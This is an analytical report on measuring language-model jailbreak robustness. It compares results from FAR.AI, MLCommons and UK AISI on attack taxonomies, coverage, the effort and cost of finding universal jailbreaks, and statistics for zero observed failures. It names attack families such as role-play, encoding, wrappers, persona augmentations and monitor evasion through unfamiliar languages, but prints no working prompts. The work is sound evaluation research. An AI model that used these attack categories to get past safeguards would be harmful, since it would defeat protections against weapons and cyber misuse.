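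Chouldechova and colleagues reply that standardising the set-up is not enough, because the grader's errors may still vary between models. This objection is strong against rankings based on differences of a few percentage points, but much weaker against the gap between Grok 4.5, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, and Claude Fable 5, with none. Grader error could explain that gap only if the graders missed nearly all of the successful attacks on Claude. The people who read 100 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, found no successful attacks among them. FAR.AI's ranking of these models seems sound for the attacks it used, though other attacks could produce a different order.

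UK AISI's finding that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097) is a harder case. It also came from a fixed procedure, in which researchers ran the 4,700 attacks from the spring 2025 competition on 19 models and compared the average success rates with the models' scores on the GPQA science test. AISI called the correlation "minimal", but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the researchers' own paper, described a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success, meaning more capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack.

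Both descriptions are defensible. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between capability and robustness. With 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one. This interval is probably too narrow, because several models came from the same developers and shared weaknesses.

The procedure also did not test all models equally. The researchers selected up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, then tried them on all 19 models. Attacks tended to work best on the model they were designed for. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had not been in the competition, so they faced no attacks designed for them, which probably made them look more robust. If models like these were also more capable than average, the true relationship between capability and robustness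 may be weaker than the measured one.

These results also depend on what counts as a failure. The attacks aimed to make AI agents break their operators' rules, and a model's resistance to them may be weak evidence of how well its safeguards prevent it from helping to make a weapon.

Comparisons between individual models better support AISI's view that more capable models are not reliably more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable, but attacks succeeded at substantially different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its robustness did not improve proportionally. These examples show that a developer can't assume a more capable model will be harder to attack. They don't establish whether capability helps on average, and 19 models are too few to settle that.

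## Attack types and how much of the attack space a test covers

Coverage is the share of a stated set that a test included. A tester who attacks four of a company's six models has covered two-thirds of them. Attack types are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of the ways to get around a safeguard. Someone has to write a taxonomy, a scheme for sorting attacks into types, and coverage is the share of those types that the test included.

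MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, argues that testers often rely on informal collections of attacks instead of a taxonomy. Different organisations then test different sets of attacks without saying so, and none of them can easily justify its coverage to an auditor.

### The MLCommons taxonomy

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts single-message attacks by how the attacker alters the message. The four families are perturbation, encoding abuse, overt carriers (such as role-play), and composition and ordering. These divide into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Each attack belongs to exactly one mechanism, so that different testers will count it the same way.

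The number seventeen partly reflects the researchers' choices. They searched academic databases and code repositories for English-language sources from 2015 to 2025, and revised the scheme until each attack they had collected fitted in one category. They kept the scheme usable by avoiding dozens of lowest-level categories, and they excluded attacks spread over several messages, indirect prompt injection and tampering with a model's training. A test that covered all seventeen mechanisms would still be limited to the kinds of single-message attack they found.

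Other researchers have drawn up quite different lists. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 strategies in seven families, one of which is persuasion. FAR.AI's list has 67 techniques. Twelve attacks, each of a different type, would cover 71% of a list of 17, 24% of a list of 50 and 18% of a list of 67.

It isn't obvious which list is best. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues compared theirs with eight others against six requirements, and found that theirs met all six while no other met more than three. But they wrote the requirements themselves, for building a benchmark.

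### Every category, but not every mechanism

In October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues applied the taxonomy in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, running twelve attacks with at least one from each of the eight categories. They dropped the attack in the "content framing and deception" category from the analysis because of a problem with the automated grader, which left results for seven categories.

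The eleven remaining attacks cover between seven and eleven of the seventeen mechanisms, or 41% to 65%. Readers can't narrow this range because MLCommons shows the attacks only to authorised auditors, so that developers can't train their models to resist those particular ones.

The benchmark applied these attacks to 264 harmful requests and eight open-weight models. Across all models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. The most effective categories were role-play and templates (35.7%) and wrappers and schemas (32.8%), while direct overrides, encoding and both kinds of perturbation ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. A test without the two most effective categories would have made the same models look much safer. Including the missing eighth category could have had a similarly large effect, making the models look either safer or less safe.

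These percentages are rough. When Maple and colleagues checked their grader against human labels, it had wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses. The unsafe rate in every category was lower than that, so the grader must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the main test. The order of the categories is probably more reliable than the figures.

The low rates also show why one attack may represent its category badly. Rates of 12% to 15% are barely above the 11.1% for plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have given harmless answers because they could not decode the encoded requests, without any safeguard being involved. Some of the attacks were also several years old, and the researchers could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the original papers. A benchmark can count a category as covered even if the attack it ran no longer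 works.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues built the tests for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard from smaller parts. They took most of their 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, then adapted them, because companies tend to patch exact copies of public jailbreaks. The techniques have four roles:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and can work alone.
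- 21 augmentations, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, support the request.
- 17 transforms change its form, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages sent after the model's first answer.

A complete attack, which Timm and colleagues call a variant, has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up. Since each augmentation can be present or absent, the 21 augmentations allow 2^21, or about 2.1 million, combinations for each core strategy. Excluding invalid combinations leaves more than 100 million variants.

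The researchers ran 1,500 attack variants. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 using techniques that tend to work. They spread both sets evenly over the core strategies, so each strategy appeared in about 43 random variants and 22 expert ones.

The targets were 360 attacker goals, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests for information that is dangerous in itself, and half stated a harmful purpose more plainly. Trying every variant on every goal for the four leading models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the researchers used a three-stage funnel:

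1. Each variant faced eight goals per domain, and advanced in any domain where it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new goals in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 goals and had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

The first stage alone took 240,000 attempts. Small screens like this can discard good attacks by chance, but probably not many. A variant that works on 75% of goals has about a 3% chance of failing on five or more of the first eight, if its results are independent across goals.

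| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A variant appears in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. Most of the random variants worked in only one domain, while the expert variants more often worked in three or more. The true counts may be higher, since FAR.AI's graders miss some real jailbreaks.

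Results for a single model also varied by domain. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the expert variants had produced ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A reader who saw only the biology results would wrongly conclude that SpaceXAI had fixed the problem.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers ran the first stage at a medium reasoning level and planned to retest any attacks that passed it at a high level. Using the medium level should not have made the two models look more robust, because Timm and colleagues find that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either.

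### What FAR.AI left out

The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which the researchers lacked the resources to run for so many variants and goals. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to plateau. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with clean results.

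FAR.AI also tested models only as chatbots, not as agents with tools. No variant combined two transforms, because models often can't read a request that has been through both. FAR.AI held some attacks back, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

### One test, several coverage figures

How much of the attack space FAR.AI covered depends on the set being counted.

| Set | Members that FAR.AI ran | Coverage |
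|---|---|---|
| Core strategies on its list | 23 of 23 | 100% |
| Pairings of a core strategy with a transform | About 358 of 391 in the random pool | About 92% |
| Valid variants | 1,500 of more than 100 million | Less than 0.0015% |
| Adaptive methods | None | 0% |

(The figure for pairings is an estimate. It assumes that each random variant was equally likely to have any one of the 17 transforms or none.)

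The 0.0015% figure is so low mostly because combinations multiply. If FAR.AI added one more augmentation to its list, the number of variants would roughly double and the percentage would halve, even though the test would be no worse.

Some claims also depend little on the percentage covered. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 100 million as for a city of one million, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share of the population it includes. Similarly, testing 1,000 random variants is enough to estimate that roughly 6% of all variants are universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

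Random samples are not enough to show that no variant works. Suppose that one variant in 10,000 is a universal jailbreak for some model. The full set would then contain at least 10,000 universal jailbreaks, any one of which is enough for an attacker, but a random sample of 1,000 variants would miss them all about 90% of the time.

Coverage of the core strategies supports the claim that a developer has dealt with the well-known kinds of attack. FAR.AI designed its test for this purpose, as a minimum standard that any frontier model should meet, and covering 23 out of 23 core strategies is good evidence for that claim. Showing that a model can resist a skilled attacker requires testing it with adaptive methods, and FAR.AI covered none of them.

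### Can random sampling replace experts?

Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of the random and expert variants in each domain on Grok and Gemini. Across the ten pairs of rates, the order was almost the same for both variants (Spearman's ρ = 0.93, where 1 would be identical). They conclude that the expert made attacks on the same weak points more effective rather than finding different ones. If so, testers could learn where a model is weak by sampling at random, which is cheap and repeatable.

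This is reasonable for comparing domains on a poorly defended model, but not for much else. The correlation is between average success rates in whole domains, so both searches could do best in chemistry, for example, while using different techniques. Ten pairs are also very few. Even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 0.98, and they are not independent because they come from only two models.

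The two searches could hardly have found very different weaknesses, because both used the same 67 techniques. The "expert" search was also the work of one person, who had to give every core strategy an equal share of the variants and did not tailor them to any model. An expert working without these constraints might have found something new.

The expert may have only refined existing attacks, but the expert's variants were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose that only 0.07% of random variants worked on a stronger model. A random sample of 1,000 would include none that worked about half the time. If the expert were again 26 times as successful, 500 expert variants would include about nine that worked.

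The expert's failure on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore better evidence of their robustness than the random search's failure, even though the expert tried fewer variants. Random sampling is still worth doing because it gives an unbiased estimate of how common working attacks are, which a hand-picked set can't provide.

### Domains, languages and access

Besides attack types, a test's coverage depends on which harms, languages, media and kinds of access the testers include. UK AISI found uneven protection across several of these. It warns that progress in safeguards can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse a tester measures.

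FAR.AI's five domains all have the potential for mass harm. Maple and colleagues point out that this leaves out hazards such as hate, self-harm and non-violent crime, which a general-purpose chatbot will often encounter. Timm and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that developers have put the most effort into preventing biological weapons and cyberattacks, so safeguards that fail there are probably weak elsewhere too. But success in those domains is not good evidence of success elsewhere. For example, Claude Fable 5's clean result in biology is little reason to think it would do as well on fraud, which its biology classifiers were not built to catch.

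The MLCommons results suggest that testers can't use models' responses to plain requests to predict which hazards will be vulnerable to attack. With an attack, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for requests about violent crime but fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for those about sexual content.

Safeguard coverage can be uneven even within a domain. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak while refusing others in the same category. A test with only a handful of attacker goals per domain could easily miss such gaps.

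The language of a test matters because a safeguard stack may include models of different abilities. AISI describes how an attacker could talk to a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. A test in English would not reveal this weakness. MLCommons tested only in English in version 0.5 of its benchmark and limited version 1.0 to text. Translation and images are a small part of FAR.AI's list of transforms.

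Users also differ in how much access they have to a model, and open-weight models give them the most. AISI notes that some customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or use an interface that lacks certain safeguards. Either may introduce weaknesses that an ordinary account doesn't have.

FAR.AI tested only closed models. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark covered only open-weight models, partly because the terms of service for closed models may forbid adversarial testing. No model appears in both sets of results, so neither set can be used to check the other.

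Each of these axes multiplies the number of combinations to test. The seventeen MLCommons mechanisms and eleven hazards make 187 combinations, of which the benchmark's eleven attacks could cover at most 121, or 65%. With ten languages there would be 1,870 combinations, and the same test in one language would cover at most 6.5%. No campaign could cover them all, so a list of the untested combinations is more useful than a single percentage.

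### Estimating the attack types nobody has seen

All the figures so far are shares of a known list. Statisticians also have a way to estimate how much is missing from a list, called the Good–Turing estimator. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, and it has since become a standard tool, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). The formula is simple:

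chance that the next find is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ total finds

Suppose a competition produces 40 successful jailbreaks. Four techniques account for 35 of them, and five others appear once each. The estimated chance that the next successful jailbreak will use a new technique is 5/40, or 12.5%. The idea is that if many techniques have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet.

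The estimate can't be used to count the missing techniques, because there could be one fairly common technique or a hundred rare ones. Like coverage, the estimate also depends on the taxonomy. If the taxonomy grouped the five rare techniques into a single type, no type would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would drop from 12.5% to zero.

Software testers already use this method. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. The "types" are the paths that inputs take through the program, so testers can count many of them even if nothing crashes. In one fuzzing campaign, the estimated chance that the next input would discover something new was about 7 in a million after twelve hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. That estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the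 next input would expose a vulnerability.

Red-teamers have no obvious equivalent of a path. If they count only successful jailbreaks, a test that finds none gives zero divided by zero. They could instead count attacks by which safeguard stopped them, but outside testers usually can't see this.

There seems to be no published Good–Turing estimate for jailbreaks or other red-team data. The closest work uses a related method, capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between separate searches. If one team finds 20 techniques, another finds 15, and 10 techniques appear in both sets, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, of which the teams have found 25. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies this method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions and cites a similar project on security audits of web applications.

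Part of the problem is a lack of suitable data. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) observes that existing catalogues of language models' errors give the final number of types but not how that number grew as researchers collected more examples. Red teams could supply this data with little extra work by reporting how many successful attacks of each type they found and in what order.

Even with the data, the estimate could mislead, because the mathematics assumes independent draws from a single fixed distribution, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out. Red-teamers instead repeat what works, copy each other and change course when a developer patches a weakness. The 63 near-copies from one person in Gray Swan's competition are an example of this repetition. Adding 60 copies of a known jailbreak to the invented example would lower the estimate from 12.5% to 5%, although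 nobody had learned anything about the techniques still missing. A contest that paid only for new techniques would push the estimate close to 100%, because nearly every type would appear only once.

The estimate also applies only to attackers who search the same way the testers did. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits it to an attacker whose resources are similar to or smaller than the tester's and whose tool is no more efficient. A more skilled attacker draws from a different distribution of attacks, where techniques the testers rarely or never tried may be common.

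FAR.AI's random pool comes closest to meeting the assumptions, because a fixed procedure drew its variants independently. But that procedure could only recombine the 67 techniques on FAR.AI's list. An estimate based on this pool could help show how many working combinations the sample missed, but not whether someone will invent a new technique.

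## Measuring the effort and cost of a jailbreak

Coverage shows which attacks a test included, but not how hard it was to find one that worked. UK AISI broke every system it tested up to the end of 2025, so recording only whether a system was broken would not distinguish between them. Measuring effort does, because some systems took minutes to break and others took most of a working day.

Testers have measured effort in hours, attempts, dollars and computation. Each unit leaves out something a real attacker would need, and a figure in one unit can rarely be converted into another.

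### Hours of expert time

UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. One of its experts took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

Part of the gap exists because the expert could use a publicly known attack on the older model but had to invent one for the newer model. The ten minutes therefore leaves out the time it took to invent the known attack. If somebody published the new attack and the developer did not fix the weakness, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes.

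In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, an extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made plainly. But a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged, and attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The comparison covers only two models and one domain, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose an expert has the same chance of succeeding in each minute of a search. If two models were equally hard to break, the newer one would take at least twice as long as the older one a third of the time, and at least 40 times as long about 2% of the time. The 40-fold gap is therefore probably real, but a twofold gap between two single searches would be weak evidence of a real difference.

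Davies reports that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak, so the gap also does not apply to the whole industry.

### Estimating hours from usage logs

The organiser of a public programme usually can't time participants the way an institute can time its own staff. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs how many hours participants spent on Anthropic's bounty programme. They divided time into equal intervals, counted those in which each person sent at least one query, and multiplied the count by the interval length.

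The time estimate depends on the length of the intervals. Suppose a participant sends queries at 10:02, 10:12, 10:50 and 14:05. With half-hour intervals, three contain a query, so the estimate is an hour and a half. With ten-minute intervals, four do, so the estimate is 40 minutes. Short intervals miss the time people spend thinking between queries, while long ones count breaks as work.

To choose a length, the researchers asked participants during the programme how many hours they had worked so far. They received 69 answers and picked the length that made the estimated total closest to the reported total. Applying that length to all participants gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours corresponds to the bottom of that range.

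The interval is wide because a conventional 90% interval would have missed the true total too often. The researchers repeatedly fitted the method to 45 of the survey answers and checked it against the other 24. To capture the true total in 90% of these checks, they had to use almost the full spread of their simulated estimates, from the 0.05th percentile to the 99.95th.

The survey results could still be wrong. Participants received $50 regardless of how many hours they reported, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may overestimate their own hours. Those who answered may also have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't. Automated attacks were a smaller problem, since excluding queries sent faster than a person could send them changed the estimate by less than 150 hours.

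Even an accurate total would not measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part, for an average of roughly 26 hours each, and many of them probably repeated each other's early failures, whereas one team working for 4,720 hours could build on what it learned. Dividing 4,720 by seven therefore does not show that Anthropic's classifiers were over 600 times as hard to break as the newer model in AISI's comparison.

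### Success over repeated attempts

Attempts are easier to count than hours, but the success rate of a single attempt says little about what happens after a hundred.

Suppose attackers succeed on 1% of single attempts against each of two systems. In the uniform system, every harmful request has a 1% chance of getting an answer on each attempt. In the patchy system, 1% of requests always get an answer and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker has answers to 63% of requests on the uniform system (1 − 0.99^100) but only 1% on the patchy one.

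Real systems fall in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each request its own success probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. The Beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, allow it to take many shapes, and its average is α/(α + β).

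| System | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every request has a 1% chance of an answer each time | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| In between: Beta with α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| Patchy: 1% of requests always get an answer, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A request with success probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives a simple rule when N is large:

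share of requests answered after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

Here C is a constant equal to Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. After many attempts, the only requests left are those with a success probability close to zero, and α describes how common they are. If α is small, there are many such requests and extra attempts achieve little. (The paper at one point gives this relationship the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

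A tester who has made n attempts per request needs only α to estimate the share of requests that will remain unanswered after N attempts. It is roughly the share unanswered after n, multiplied by (n/N)^α. If 40% of requests remain unanswered after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, then about 16% will remain after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this shortcut on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000, then made the 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's true success probability equals its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points, because it assumes that if the first 100 attempts at a request all fail, every later attempt will fail too.

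The better method's errors were small, but nine of its twelve forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, and only two were too high. Its largest error was a forecast of 83% when the true figure was 89%.

The experiment also showed that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than one that uses a specially trained attacking model. By 15 attempts, the random method had moved ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other method. A developer who tested only one attempt with each method would have misjudged which was the greater threat over many attempts.

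The method is less certain to work on the best-defended systems. The two targets, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were small models, and every attack eventually succeeded on more than 70% of requests. If a tester makes 100 attempts per request and none succeeds, α can't be estimated. The Beta model also implies that every request eventually gets an answer, which would be false if a filter always blocked some requests. And it assumes that the odds of success stay the same throughout, although a developer may notice a thousand attempts and close the account.

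### Campaigns that end without a break

If a team attacks a model for 40 hours and finds no jailbreak, it knows only that finding one would have taken it more than 40 hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored because it gives only a lower bound. Leaving out censored campaigns makes jailbreaks look quicker to find than they are, since only the successful searches remain. Recording this campaign as a 40-hour success would have a similar effect.

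Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each patient for as long as that patient was observed.

Suppose eight testers attack the same model separately. Three find a jailbreak, after 2, 5 and 9 hours. The other five stop without finding one, after 4, 6, 10, 10 and 10 hours. At each success, the estimator includes only the testers who were still searching.

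| Hours | Testers still searching | Successes | Estimated share with no jailbreak yet | Estimated share with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 87.5% × 5/6 = 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 72.9% × 3/4 = 54.7% | 45.3% |

Plotting the last column against time gives a discovery curve, which shows that a tester has about a 45% chance of finding a jailbreak within nine hours. Dividing three successes by eight testers would give 37.5%, which is too low because two testers left before nine hours. Averaging the times of the three successful searches would give 5.3 hours, which ignores the five unsuccessful ones. The curve stops at ten hours, so it can't show whether the remaining testers would ever have succeeded.

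The method assumes that people stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. This is reasonable if they stop because their contracts ran out. But if they give up because they are getting nowhere, the people who remain are more likely to succeed than those who left, and the curve makes the model look easier to break than it is. Volunteers in a public competition probably give up for this reason quite often.

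*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to AI agents that use software tools, counting attack strategies instead of hours. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompts and stopped at the first success. It succeeded against Qwen3-Next on about 85% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 29%. Every unsuccessful search stopped after ten strategies, so the Kaplan–Meier curve here is identical to a running count of successes. The curve would be more informative in human campaigns, where people stop at different times.

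The researchers also propose summarising the curve with a single number, restricted mean jailbreak discovery, which adds up the discovery rate after each strategy. Suppose an attacker tries ten strategies on models A and B and breaks each model on half of the prompts. If all the successes on model A come from the first strategy, its score is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If all the successes on model B come from the tenth, its score is 0.5. The attack success rates are the same, but model B took ten times as much effort to break.

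Discovery times can also show what makes an attack faster. Talokar and colleagues estimated the hazard, the chance that the next strategy works when all earlier ones have failed. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard was between 1.18 and 2.08 times as high in Urdu as in English. For Qwen3-Next, it was between 0.44 and 0.74 times as high in Telugu as in English, apparently because the agent used its tools less well and did not finish the harmful task. The confidence intervals on the discovery curves are probably too narrow because they treat the 176 prompts as independent, although the prompts are four versions each of 44 tasks.

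### FAR.AI's dollar estimates

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues report headline costs of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is the amount they spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, which implies that they spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

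An attacker needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure that it is reliable. The researchers therefore made a separate estimate for an imagined attacker who takes attack variants in random order and does the following with each:

1. Try the variant on eight requests and discard it unless at least four succeed.
2. Continue to 103 requests and accept the variant if at least 75% succeed.
3. Stop at the first variant accepted, or go on to the next one.

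The number 103 comes from a standard calculation. It is the smallest sample that will usually (80% of the time) recognise a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests, while accepting one that works on only 75% no more than 5% of the time. The cost is then a product of four numbers:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose an attempt costs $0.05 and one variant in ten passes the first step. The average variant then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. If 20 of 1,000 variants would pass both steps, the attacker tries about 50 before finding one. With a correction factor of 2 for near-duplicates, the cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or about $88.

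By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 (chemistry) to $206 (cyber) for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skips the cheap first step and tests every variant in full would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini, so the cost depends as much on how efficiently the attacker tests as on the safeguards.

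Grok cost less to break than Gemini under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is fairly secure, but the size of the gap varies with the method and the measure used. Gemini cost 4.8 times as much as Grok in the headline figures, but 2.4 times as much for the typical domain under the two-step method, and 3.6 times as much without the first step.

Parts of the formula are also hard to defend as measures of security. The price per attempt depends on what the developer charges, so a company could double its model's apparent robustness by doubling its prices. A stricter definition of a universal jailbreak lowers rather than raises the estimated cost of finding one, partly because confirming a very high success rate takes fewer requests.

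The correction for near-duplicates is also questionable. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas. But if an attacker draws variants at random from a fixed pool, the expected wait for the first success depends on how many variants work, not on how similar they are. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to fix ten versions of one idea at once.

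### The $14,200 lower limit

The random search found no universal jailbreak in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and domain, including all ten for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing by zero successes would give an infinite cost, so the researchers divided by three instead. They chose three because a search that should find three working variants on average has only a 5% chance of finding none. They report the cost as more than $14,200.

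They interpret this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This is too strong, because the calculation gives a lower bound on the average cost, not on the cost to any particular attacker. If three variants in 1,000 worked, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average to find one, but would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

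The limit itself is also puzzling because it is the same for all 12 combinations, although the formula starts from each model's own price per attempt. For a model on which almost nothing passes the first step, using 30 requests in that step instead of one should raise the cost about thirtyfold, but the published limit rises only from $13,900 to $14,200. It seems to be a common ceiling rather than a separate estimate for each model, so it can't be used to compare Claude with GPT, or either of them with Grok in biology.

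Above all, the limit applies only to attackers who search as FAR.AI did. Such attackers draw at random from the same pool of static attacks, already have FAR.AI's software, don't count their own time as a cost and never lose an account. The limit also holds only if the graders missed no jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues say their costs allow relative comparisons but are not absolute prices for attackers without their tools.

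A skilled person might pay much less. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the seven hours that AISI's expert spent on the newer model would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's limit. That model may have been easier to break than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the lower limit applies only to random search, so somebody with a better method might break either of them for less. An attacker without FAR.AI's software, however, would have to build or buy something similar before spending the $58 on Grok.

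### Computation and calls to the model

Prices change, so some researchers measure the computation that an attack uses. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and plot the success rate against the total. One attack might send a model 100 ready-made prompts, while another runs a long optimisation before sending its first. A FLOP count includes that optimisation, which a limit on the number of queries does not cover.

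*Risk Under Pressure* summarises the curve with two measures, the computation needed to reach a chosen success rate and the risk gained per FLOP. The researchers applied the framework to ten models from three families at four stages of training. Further safety training did not always increase the computation needed to break a model, and larger models were more resistant to attacks that use the model's gradients.

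*Fair ASR* (2026) raises two objections. Outsiders generally can't find out how many FLOPs a closed model uses, so they can't get an exact count for most of the systems FAR.AI tested. A single total also combines resources that limit attackers in different ways. An attacker may have plenty of computing power but only a few hundred queries before the developer closes the account. *Fair ASR* therefore proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model. This is practical for closed models, though it ignores the resources the attacker uses in preparation.

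Calls also differ in how much computation they take. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) compares asking for several answers to one prompt with writing a new variant each time. Repeating a prompt is less effective per answer because a prompt that has failed once is probably one of the weaker ones, which is also why the patchy system holds up better than the uniform one. But the model has already processed the prompt, so another answer to it takes less computation than an answer to a new variant. If processing a prompt takes as much computation as generating an answer, the attack that needs the least computation in the paper's model uses about four answers per variant. The same attacks could therefore rank differently depending on whether effort is measured in variants, answers or FLOPs.

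Measuring a defence's effect as a ratio avoids having to choose a universal unit of effort. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost of a successful jailbreak as the average effort per attacker goal divided by the success rate, then divides the cost with a defence by the cost without it. For example, if attackers send five messages per goal to an undefended model and succeed on half of the goals, each success takes an average of ten messages. If they send 20 messages per goal to the defended model and succeed on 10%, each success takes an average of 200 messages, so the ratio is 20.

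Dividing total effort by the number of successes works well when successes are common. If attackers send 20 messages for each of 100 goals and succeed only once overall, the estimate is 2,000 messages per success, but a second lucky success would halve it. If they never succeed, the test gives only a lower limit on the effort needed.

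## What zero observed failures proves statistically

A test with no observed failures shows that the failure rate is unlikely to be high, but not that it is zero. How high it could still be depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

If a safeguard fails on each trial with the same probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For a safeguard that fails 1% of the time, that chance is 37% in 100 trials (0.99^100) and about 1 in 23,000 in 1,000 trials.

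The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small clinical trials, where often no patient has the side effect that doctors are worried about. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large, an approximation called the rule of three. It is usually credited to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, although medical writers discussed it as early as 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

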